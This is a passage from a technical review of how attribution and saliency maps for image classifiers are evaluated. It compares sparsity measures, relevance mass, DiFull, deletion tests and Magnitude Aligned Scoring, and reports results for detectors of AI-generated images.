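They explain the effect for single-layer models, which multiply each feature by a weight and sum the results. The worst perturbation moves every feature by ε in the harmful direction, which reduces the model's margin by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. Every nonzero weight therefore adds to this reduction, even if its feature barely helps. Under some assumptions about the data, they prove that an average training step shrinks the weights of features whose association with the label is weaker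 than ε. In these models, Integrated Gradients gives a feature no relevance if its weight is zero, so sparse weights lead to sparse maps.

The researchers then tested the effect on small convolutional networks for images and on single-layer models for tables of data. They compared adversarial training with L1 regularisation, which penalizes the sum of the absolute weights directly. The table shows the rise in the Gini index of Integrated Gradients maps and the loss of accuracy, both relative to ordinary training:

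| Dataset | Gini gain, adversarial | Accuracy loss, adversarial | Gini gain, L1 | Accuracy loss, L1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 0.06 | 0.8% | 0.004 | 0.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 0.06 | 4.7% | 0.008 | 3.4% |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 0.081 | 0.57% | 0.022 | 1.51% |
| Mushroom (table) | 0.06 | 2.5% | 0.06 | 2.6% |
| Spambase (table) | 0.17 | 0.9% | 0.15 | 0.1% |

Adversarial training helped clearly on images but little or not at all on tabular data, where the models have one layer and penalizing the weights works almost as well. The researchers describe the loss of accuracy as small, but the 4.7% loss on Fashion-MNIST seems too large for that description. They report gains instead of raw scores because some inputs are already sparse. Most of an MNIST image is black, and Integrated Gradients gives no relevance to pixels that match its baseline image. With a black baseline,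 even an ordinary model therefore gets a high Gini index.

Gong, Dou and Farnia (2024) built on this result in *Structured Gradient-based Interpretations via Norm-Regularized Adversarial Training*. They designed versions of adversarial training that make gradient maps sparse, either pixel by pixel or in groups. They prefer this to making a finished map sparse, which they say often significantly reduces fidelity to the original gradient map.

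Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, extended the theory to two-layer networks. They study a training objective that is closely related to adversarial training, and identical to it for certain loss functions. As the data and the network grow and ε shrinks at a suitable rate, the solutions approach a classifier that is as accurate as possible. Among such classifiers, it has the lowest total of network complexity and average L1 norm of the gradient (the sum of the gradient's absolute values). Minimising this total favours sparse gradients. For example, the gradients (3, 4) and (5, 0) both have length 5, but their L1 norms are 7 and 5.

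Halving every gradient halves the L1 norm but leaves the Gini index unchanged, so a lower L1 norm alone does not imply a more concentrated map. Lunk and colleagues therefore also used the Hoyer measure of sparsity, which does not depend on scale, and found that adversarially trained networks had sparser gradients.

Adversarial training changes the model, so a sparser map may accurately show that the new model depends on fewer pixels. A display floor makes the map sparser without changing the model. The Gini index can rise by the same amount in both cases.

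### Evidence spread over the whole image

All these measures give better scores to more concentrated maps, but a model's evidence may not be concentrated. Suppose a classifier tells day from night by the average brightness of a photograph. Every pixel has the same weight in the average, so the correct gradient map is uniform. It gets the worst possible scores: a Gini index of 0, an entropy of ln N and a Mass@1/2 of 0.5. An incorrect map that highlights one corner of the sky would score far better.

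Kuturin and colleagues also treat the traces of image generation as evidence of this kind. Some of their detector's forensic features are designed to capture it. One group summarises the frequency spectrum of the central part of the photograph, which depends on every pixel in that part. However, adding the forensic features to the encoder's features changed the selected detector's validation score by only 0.0009, so the forensic features are weak evidence about what that detector depends on.

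A model also may not use all of the evidence when it is spread across the whole image. If every patch contains the same generation artifact, a detector could rely on only a handful of patches, and a concentrated map would then be correct.

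## Whether a concentrated map is a faithful one

Researchers who report relevance mass often want it to count as evidence of faithfulness. Their reasoning has three steps:

1. The model relies on the target region and on nothing else.
2. A faithful map puts relevance where the model relies.
3. Any relevance outside the target is therefore an error in the map.

If the first two statements are true, an evaluator can penalize a map for relevance outside the target, but can't conclude that a map with high relevance mass is faithful. The target mask itself, used as an attribution map, would have a relevance mass and pixel AP of 1, even though it was made without using the model.

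### When the model uses more than the target

The first statement is often false, because classifiers use context. In *Towards Measuring Bias in Image Classification*, Schaaf, de Mitri and colleagues (2021) deliberately trained networks to do this. They added a ball to every cat picture in a training set, without overlapping the cat, and left the dog pictures alone. An EfficientNet trained on these pictures classified 99% of similar test pictures correctly, but only 74% of test pictures without balls. The same architecture trained on ordinary pictures classified 97% correctly on both test sets.

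The researchers then compared attribution maps from four methods. In the networks trained without balls, the cat had a relevance mass of 0.7 to 0.9. In the biased networks, the cat's relevance mass fell to between 0.2 and 0.5, while the ball's rose from about 0.1 or less to between 0.3 and 0.8. The dog's relevance mass hardly changed.

By the three-step argument, at least half of the relevance in the biased networks' cat maps would be an error. Schaaf and colleagues instead attributed the fall in relevance mass to the model, which had come to rely on the ball instead of the cat. The loss of accuracy supports their interpretation because it is measured from the model's predictions, not from a map. Relevance mass alone could not have shown whether the map was wrong or the model was not using the cat.

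A mask can also miss part of the evidence. Kuturin and colleagues' masks for inserted objects leave out a median 34.5% of the changed area. If a detector responded equally to every changed pixel, a faithful map would spread its relevance evenly over those pixels, and its relevance mass for the median photograph would be only 0.655. In 37 of the 368 edited photographs, more of the change lay outside the mask than inside, so the faithful map would score below 0.5.

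The detector may also not respond to an edit. In the main run, the selected detector missed 125 of the 200 edits. A missed edit can still raise the detector's score without taking it over the threshold, but some of these edits may not have affected the score, in which case a map would have no effect to show. An evaluator could check by pasting the original pixels back over the edit and seeing whether the score falls. Kuturin and colleagues discuss this kind of replacement because it keeps the altered image realistic, but their published deletion results use blurring or an average colour.

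### Controlling which pixels can affect the output

One way to answer these objections is to build images for which the first statement holds, such as Arras and colleagues' artificial scenes. Even in these scenes, the plain background can be relevant to a network's answer. To answer "no" when asked whether a scene contains a red sphere, a network has to use information from the places where one could be.

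A year before the study of model guidance, Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022), in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, went further and changed the network itself. They started with the two-by-two grid of photographs, where a map's score is the share of positive relevance in the correct quarter. They used only photographs that the network had classified with at least 99% confidence, so that the other quarters should contain little evidence for the class. But in one grid, dogs of two breeds sat in opposite corners, and the features of one dog affected the network's score for the other's breed. A map that highlighted both dogs therefore scored lower, even though it correctly showed what the network had used.

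In their stricter test, called DiFull, each photograph passes through the convolutional layers separately and has its own classification head, the last part of the network, which produces the class scores. A photograph cannot affect the scores of the other three, so any relevance outside the right quarter is definitely an error. The researchers also put photographs of the same class in two opposite corners, to catch methods that highlight anything resembling the class. They tested two networks trained on ImageNet, with each method applied at its usual layer:

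| Method | Ordinary grid | DiFull | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient methods | Poor | Nearly perfect | The gradient of a disconnected pixel is zero |
| Grad-CAM | Good | Worse | It pools gradients over the whole grid, so it marks both photographs of the class |
| RISE | Poor | Poor | Pixels that share a random mask with the target get credit too |

Grad-CAM has higher relevance mass than the gradient methods in the ordinary grid, yet it puts relevance on pixels that cannot affect the output. Part of its lead comes from explaining only the last layers of the network, which is an easier task. When Rao and colleagues applied the methods at the same layer, some of the differences almost disappeared.

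DiFull detects only relevance assigned to the wrong photograph. As Rao and colleagues acknowledge, it can't test whether relevance falls on the right pixels within the correct one. A map that marks only the grass in a horse photograph would pass, even if the network used the horse.

### Smoother maps and faithfulness

Rao and colleagues' experiments also show how making a map easier to read can make it less faithful. They blurred maps from Integrated Gradients and from gradient × input, which multiplies each pixel's gradient by its value. On the VGG11 network, blurring separated positive and negative scores that had looked like noise, and the positive ones gathered in the correct quarter. With a blur 257 pixels wide, Integrated Gradients scored higher than Grad-CAM on the ordinary grid, even though Integrated Gradients explained the whole network.

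Each photograph in the grid was 224 pixels wide, so the blur carried some relevance across the borders. The blur improved one localisation score but slightly lowered DiFull scores, because it wrongly placed some relevance on pixels that could not have affected the output.

The benefit also depended on the network. On ResNet18, blurring helped Integrated Gradients but not gradient × input. The researchers suspected batch normalisation, which re-centres the signals between layers and so changes their signs. When they added it to VGG11, blurring stopped helping gradient × input.

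A display floor also simplifies a map, but it removes faint relevance instead of spreading it out. With the selected detector, an 80% floor raised the relevance mass of Kuturin and colleagues' region_ensemble map from 0.278 to 0.476. The floor removed correct relevance if the detector used many faint patches, and errors if those patches were noise, but the rise in relevance mass is the same in both cases.

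### A baseline that guarantees high relevance mass

Geiger and colleagues argue that Integrated Gradients is more faithful when the baseline image is a healthy version of the patient's scan. They prove that if the healthy version differs from the scan only in the diseased pixels, all the relevance falls on those pixels. Integrated Gradients multiplies a pixel's average gradient by the difference between the scan and the baseline, so a pixel that is the same in both gets zero relevance.

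This holds for any differentiable model, including one that relies heavily on healthy tissue. Suppose a model's score is 2a + 3b − 3, where pixel a is diseased and pixel b is healthy. Both have the value 1 in the scan, so the score is 2.

| Baseline | Score at baseline | Relevance of a | Relevance of b | Relevance mass on a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black image (a = 0, b = 0) | −3 | 2 | 3 | 0.4 |
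| Healthy version (a = 0, b = 1) | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1.0 |

Both maps correctly account for the difference between the scan's score and the baseline's. The map with the healthy baseline has higher relevance mass because it shows only what the disease added to the score, which may be what a doctor wants to know. It does not show everything the same model's score depends on, because blacking out the healthy pixel would lower the score by 3, compared with 2 for the diseased pixel.

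To test the theory, the researchers implanted tumour-shaped objects into healthy brain scans, so each altered scan had an exact healthy counterpart. Agreement between map and mask gradually worsened as the baseline moved away from the original scan. This result supports their claim about localisation, but it does not test whether the classifier also used the rest of the brain.

### How a deletion test works

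A deletion test measures faithfulness by changing the image, so it needs no target mask:

1. Rank the pixels or patches by relevance.
2. Replace the highest-ranked ones with something neutral, such as a blur.
3. Run the model again and record how far its score has fallen.
4. Replace the next group, and repeat until the last step.

The mean fall is the AOPC, the area over the perturbation curve. If f(p) is the score after p of P steps, then:

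AOPC = [sum over p from 0 to P of (f(0) − f(p))] / (P + 1)

Suppose an image has four patches that add 3, 2, 1 and 0 to the score. Removing them in that order gives cumulative score drops of 0, 3, 5, 6 and 6, starting before any removal, so the AOPC is their mean, 4.0. The reverse order gives 2.0. Random orders average 3.0, so the best map scores 1.0 above random. An insertion test instead starts from a blurred or blank image and adds the highest-ranked pixels first.

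Like pixel AP, the deletion test uses only the order of the scores, so squaring non-negative scores can concentrate a map without changing its AOPC. A good AOPC is therefore evidence for the map's ranking but not for how concentrated it is.

A low AOPC does not always mean that the ranking is wrong either. Schaaf and colleagues ran a deletion test on their cat and dog networks, replacing a nine-by-nine square of pixels with random values at each of 100 steps. These are the AOPC scores for EfficientNet:

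| Training pictures | Grad-CAM, cat | Grad-CAM, dog | Integrated Gradients, cat | Integrated Gradients, dog | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With balls | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.72 | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| Without balls | 0.02 | 0.35 | 0.04 | 0.18 | 0.04 |

In the network trained with balls, the dog had high relevance mass, but deleting the highlighted pixels did not change the "dog" score. The researchers conclude that the network hardly uses the dog's features. It can output "dog" whenever it detects no ball, and covering up a dog never adds one. If so, the dog maps were misleading despite their high relevance mass.

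The network trained without balls shows the opposite pattern, with scores near zero for cats. It cannot rely on a ball and classifies 97% of the pictures correctly, so it presumably uses the cats. The scores may be near zero because the network outputs "cat" by default when noise covers the animal. The score for "cat" would then stay high however well a map ranked the cat's pixels. With only two classes, a deletion test may reveal little about whichever class is the default.

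Evidence that covers a large area causes another problem. In a second experiment, Schaaf and colleagues trained a network on apples that always appeared in front of apple trees. On the apple images, all four methods had an AOPC of 0.07 or less, compared with 0.13 for random order. The researchers take this as a sign that the network used the background. In an image 224 pixels wide, 100 squares cover at most 16% of the area, which would leave most of the tree visible. However, a poor map of a small object could also produce such a low score.

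### A map with all relevance outside the mask removed

Replacing pixels can also produce an image unlike any the model saw in training. The score may then fall because the image is unfamiliar, not because the model has lost evidence. Geiger and colleagues were concerned about this in medical scans, where signs of disease are subtle, so they built a map to check the test.

The researchers took Integrated Gradients maps with an all-zero baseline and set every score outside the expert's mask to zero. This raised the relevance mass to 1 by construction, from an average of 0.15 on the oesophagus recordings, 0.08 on the chest X-rays and 0.35 on the brain scans. If deletion tests gave better scores to medically correct maps, the classifier's confidence should have fallen quickly as the researchers removed pixels in the order given by the restricted map.

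According to the main text, the restricted map failed to produce a low confidence curve on any of the three datasets. The appendix makes the weaker claim that the map's curve was not consistently among the lowest, especially when the researchers removed the top-ranked pixels one group at a time instead of growing a square around its centre. The results also depended on whether they replaced pixels with the image's average, the midpoint between its extremes, or the average healthy scan.

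Geiger and colleagues suggest that the classifier may use information outside the mask, or that the fall in confidence may come mostly from how unnatural the altered images are. Their experiment cannot separate these explanations, and they decided not to use deletion tests as a measure of medically meaningful faithfulness. If the first explanation is right, removing the relevance outside the mask raised relevance mass to its maximum but made the map less faithful.

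The restricted map may also have ranked the pixels inside the mask badly. In the oesophagus recordings, disease can show up as missing pressure, with values close to the all-zero baseline, so the most important pixels may have been given little relevance, and removing everything outside the mask cannot correct that.

### Magnitude Aligned Scoring

In *Attribution Quality Metrics with Magnitude Alignment*, Walker, Simon and colleagues (2024) try to make deletion and insertion tests sensitive to the size of the relevance values. They prove that adding a constant to every pixel's relevance leaves four common scores from these tests unchanged. In their view, a pixel's relevance should be proportional to the change it causes in the output, and a constant offset breaks that proportion.

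Their measure, Magnitude Aligned Scoring (MAS), adds a penalty to the ordinary test. At each step of the insertion version, the evaluator computes two numbers. The model response is the model's score for the class, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and the density response is the share of the map's total absolute relevance added so far. The penalty is the absolute difference between them:

MAS insertion = average model response − average penalty

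The deletion version adds the penalty instead, because lower scores are better there.

Suppose the model response rises to 0.6, 0.9, 1 and 1 as an evaluator adds four patches. The table compares a map with two more concentrated versions of itself, made by raising its scores to a power:

| Map | Share of relevance in each patch | Average model response | Average penalty | MAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
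| Original | 0.40, 0.30, 0.20, 0.10 | 0.875 | 0.125 | 0.750 |
| Squared | 0.53, 0.30, 0.13, 0.03 | 0.875 | 0.042 | 0.833 |
| Eighth power | 0.91, 0.09, 0.00, 0.00 | 0.875 | 0.101 | 0.774 |

An ordinary insertion test gives these maps the same score. The MAS score improves with concentration until the relevance matches the model's response, then worsens. Relevance mass has no such limit, so if the first patch is the target, the eighth-power map has the highest relevance mass, at 0.91.

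MAS can still favour a map that is too concentrated. Suppose any one of four patches is enough for the model to reach its full score, so no patch matters more than another. The model response is then 1 at every step. A map that puts all its relevance on one patch scores 1, while a map that spreads it equally over the four scores 0.625.

Walker and colleagues illustrate MAS with two maps of a warplane. The noisier map has the higher average model response, 0.992 against 0.975, but also the larger penalty, 0.183 against 0.067. MAS therefore scores the sharper map higher, at 0.908 against 0.809. The researchers treat this as the expected result and hope that MAS will encourage sharp maps with little noise. They report that MAS is four times as sensitive to changes in a map as existing measures and twice as consistent. It is more sensitive partly by design, because it uses the sizes of the attribution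 scores, which the older tests ignore.

### Deletion results for the AI-image detector

Kuturin and colleagues ran a deletion test on the same maps they scored for localisation. They divided the detector's square view into 576 patches and blurred them in stages, with cutoffs at 15%, 30%, 45%, 60%, 80% and 100% of the ranking. The first stage covers about 86 patches, so the order within those patches doesn't affect the deletion test, whereas pixel AP depends heavily on the top of the ranking.

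The table shows each map's gain in AOPC over random noise with the selected detector, with 95% intervals:

| Map | Gain on 200 edited photographs | Gain on 60 generated images |
|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.177 (0.148 to 0.208) | 0.106 (0.071 to 0.148) |
| occlusion | 0.176 (0.139 to 0.220) | 0.113 (0.062 to 0.155) |
| attention rollout | 0.159 (0.126 to 0.197) | 0.078 (0.056 to 0.100) |
| region_ensemble | 0.155 (0.124 to 0.193) | 0.059 (0.026 to 0.089) |
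| object_region | 0.135 (0.105 to 0.170) | 0.037 (−0.013 to 0.076) |
| SmoothGrad | 0.128 (0.093 to 0.176) | 0.069 (0.045 to 0.096) |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.119 (0.088 to 0.158) | 0.069 (0.048 to 0.092) |
| compact_region | 0.082 (0.050 to 0.117) | 0.026 (−0.002 to 0.051) |
| raw attention | 0.065 (0.032 to 0.103) | −0.032 (−0.073 to 0.004) |
| pool_occlusion | 0.064 (0.035 to 0.101) | 0.066 (0.042 to 0.093) |
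| patch_anomaly | 0.051 (0.029 to 0.075) | 0.005 (−0.028 to 0.038) |
| pool_decomposition | 0.045 (0.019 to 0.073) | 0.052 (0.024 to 0.085) |
| centred blob | 0.037 (−0.055 to 0.098) | −0.058 (−0.120 to −0.002) |
| LayerCAM | 0.025 (−0.007 to 0.074) | 0.015 (−0.005 to 0.036) |
| image edges | 0.015 (−0.009 to 0.040) | −0.037 (−0.085 to 0.005) |
| Grad-CAM | 0.006 (−0.034 to 0.053) | −0.042 (−0.077 to −0.011) |
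| Grad-CAM++ | −0.002 (−0.027 to 0.036) | −0.016 (−0.038 to 0.007) |

Twelve maps clearly beat noise on the edited photographs, and eight do so on the generated images. If no map were better than noise, about one of the 34 intervals would lie entirely above zero by chance, so most of these gains are probably real.

Good localisation did not guarantee a gain. The centred blob had a pixel AP of 0.462, almost the highest in the run, but it showed no clear gain on the edits and did worse than noise on the generated images. pool_decomposition ranked the edited pixels worse than noise did (0.138 against 0.170) but beat noise on both sets of images. Occlusion had one of the two largest gains despite a modest pixel AP of 0.256.

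Relevance mass also doesn't always match the gain on the edits. Raw attention has the second-highest relevance mass, 0.280, and attention rollout has only 0.195, but rollout's gain is more than twice as large. RISE has the largest gain, although relevance mass is undefined for nearly all of its maps. The deletion test can still use those maps because it needs only each map's ranking.

Rank correlations calculated from the published averages summarise the pattern. They leave out RISE and random noise, and relevance mass and pixel AP come from the edited photographs in every case:

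| Gain in AOPC | Relevance mass, 16 maps | Pixel AP, 16 maps | Relevance mass, without controls | Pixel AP, without controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On edited photographs | 0.60 | 0.39 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| On generated images | 0.22 | −0.13 | 0.40 | 0.14 |

Over the 16 maps, relevance mass seems to predict the gain on edits better than pixel AP does, but much of the difference comes from the blob and the edge map. Without them, the correlation is 0.75 for relevance mass and 0.65 for pixel AP, and 14 maps are far too few to tell the two apart. If the methods were an independent sample, a 95% interval for the 0.65 would be roughly 0.2 to 0.9.

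The correlations are much weaker for fully generated images, the kind the detector learned to recognise. The two sets of gains agree fairly well, at 0.80 over the 16 maps. A method's deletion score on one set of images therefore predicted its deletion score on the other better than either localisation measure did.

### A different detector and a different replacement

The gains above all come from blurring, and occlusion makes its maps by blurring patches. Kuturin and colleagues acknowledge that this circularity favours perturbation methods. They tried a second replacement, the average colour, only on the first-fix detector. The table shows the average gain over random noise on edited photographs:

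| Map | Blur, 368 photographs | Average colour, 120 of them |
|---|---|---|
| object_region | −0.755 | 2.359 |
| region_ensemble | −0.835 | 1.798 |
| compact_region | −1.055 | 0.781 |
| centred blob | −0.761 | 1.412 |

The sign flips in every row, including the blob's. The region maps' gains under blur were also negative on the 120 photographs, so the change of sample doesn't explain the reversal for those maps. But the 95% intervals for the region maps include zero under both replacements, and a few photographs dominate the averages. object_region's median gain under average colour is −0.077, and it beats noise on only 53 of the 120 photographs. The table is better evidence that the test is unstable on this detector than that the maps change from bad to good.

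With the first-fix detector, no map had a clear gain on edited photographs. That detector missed nearly all of the edits in the earlier benchmark, and Kuturin and colleagues suspect that it responded too little for any map to explain. Of the 26 comparisons across both sets of images, two had intervals above zero, both on generated images, which the researchers consider about what chance would produce. The same protocol separated twelve maps from noise on the selected detector, so a ranking of methods by AOPC applies only to the detector and replacement used.

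### Whether faithfulness measures agree with each other

Faithfulness measures do not all agree, so an evaluator cannot check relevance mass against just any of them. Walker and colleagues cite earlier work showing that common insertion and deletion tests rank methods inconsistently from image to image, and that the choice of replacement for removed pixels can change the ranking.

Kuturin and colleagues also measured infidelity, which compares the change in score that a map predicts for a random perturbation with the actual change. Unlike AOPC, it depends on the size of the relevance scores as well as their order. In a separate run on 184 images, Integrated Gradients had an infidelity of 3.31, compared with about 1.1 to 1.2 for the trivial controls, where lower is better. Integrated Gradients still clearly beats noise in the deletion test on both sets of images. Because the two results come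 from different runs, they don't show that the same maps do well on one measure and badly on the other. Both results can hold, though, because a map can rank patches usefully while its scores are badly out of proportion to the patches' effects.
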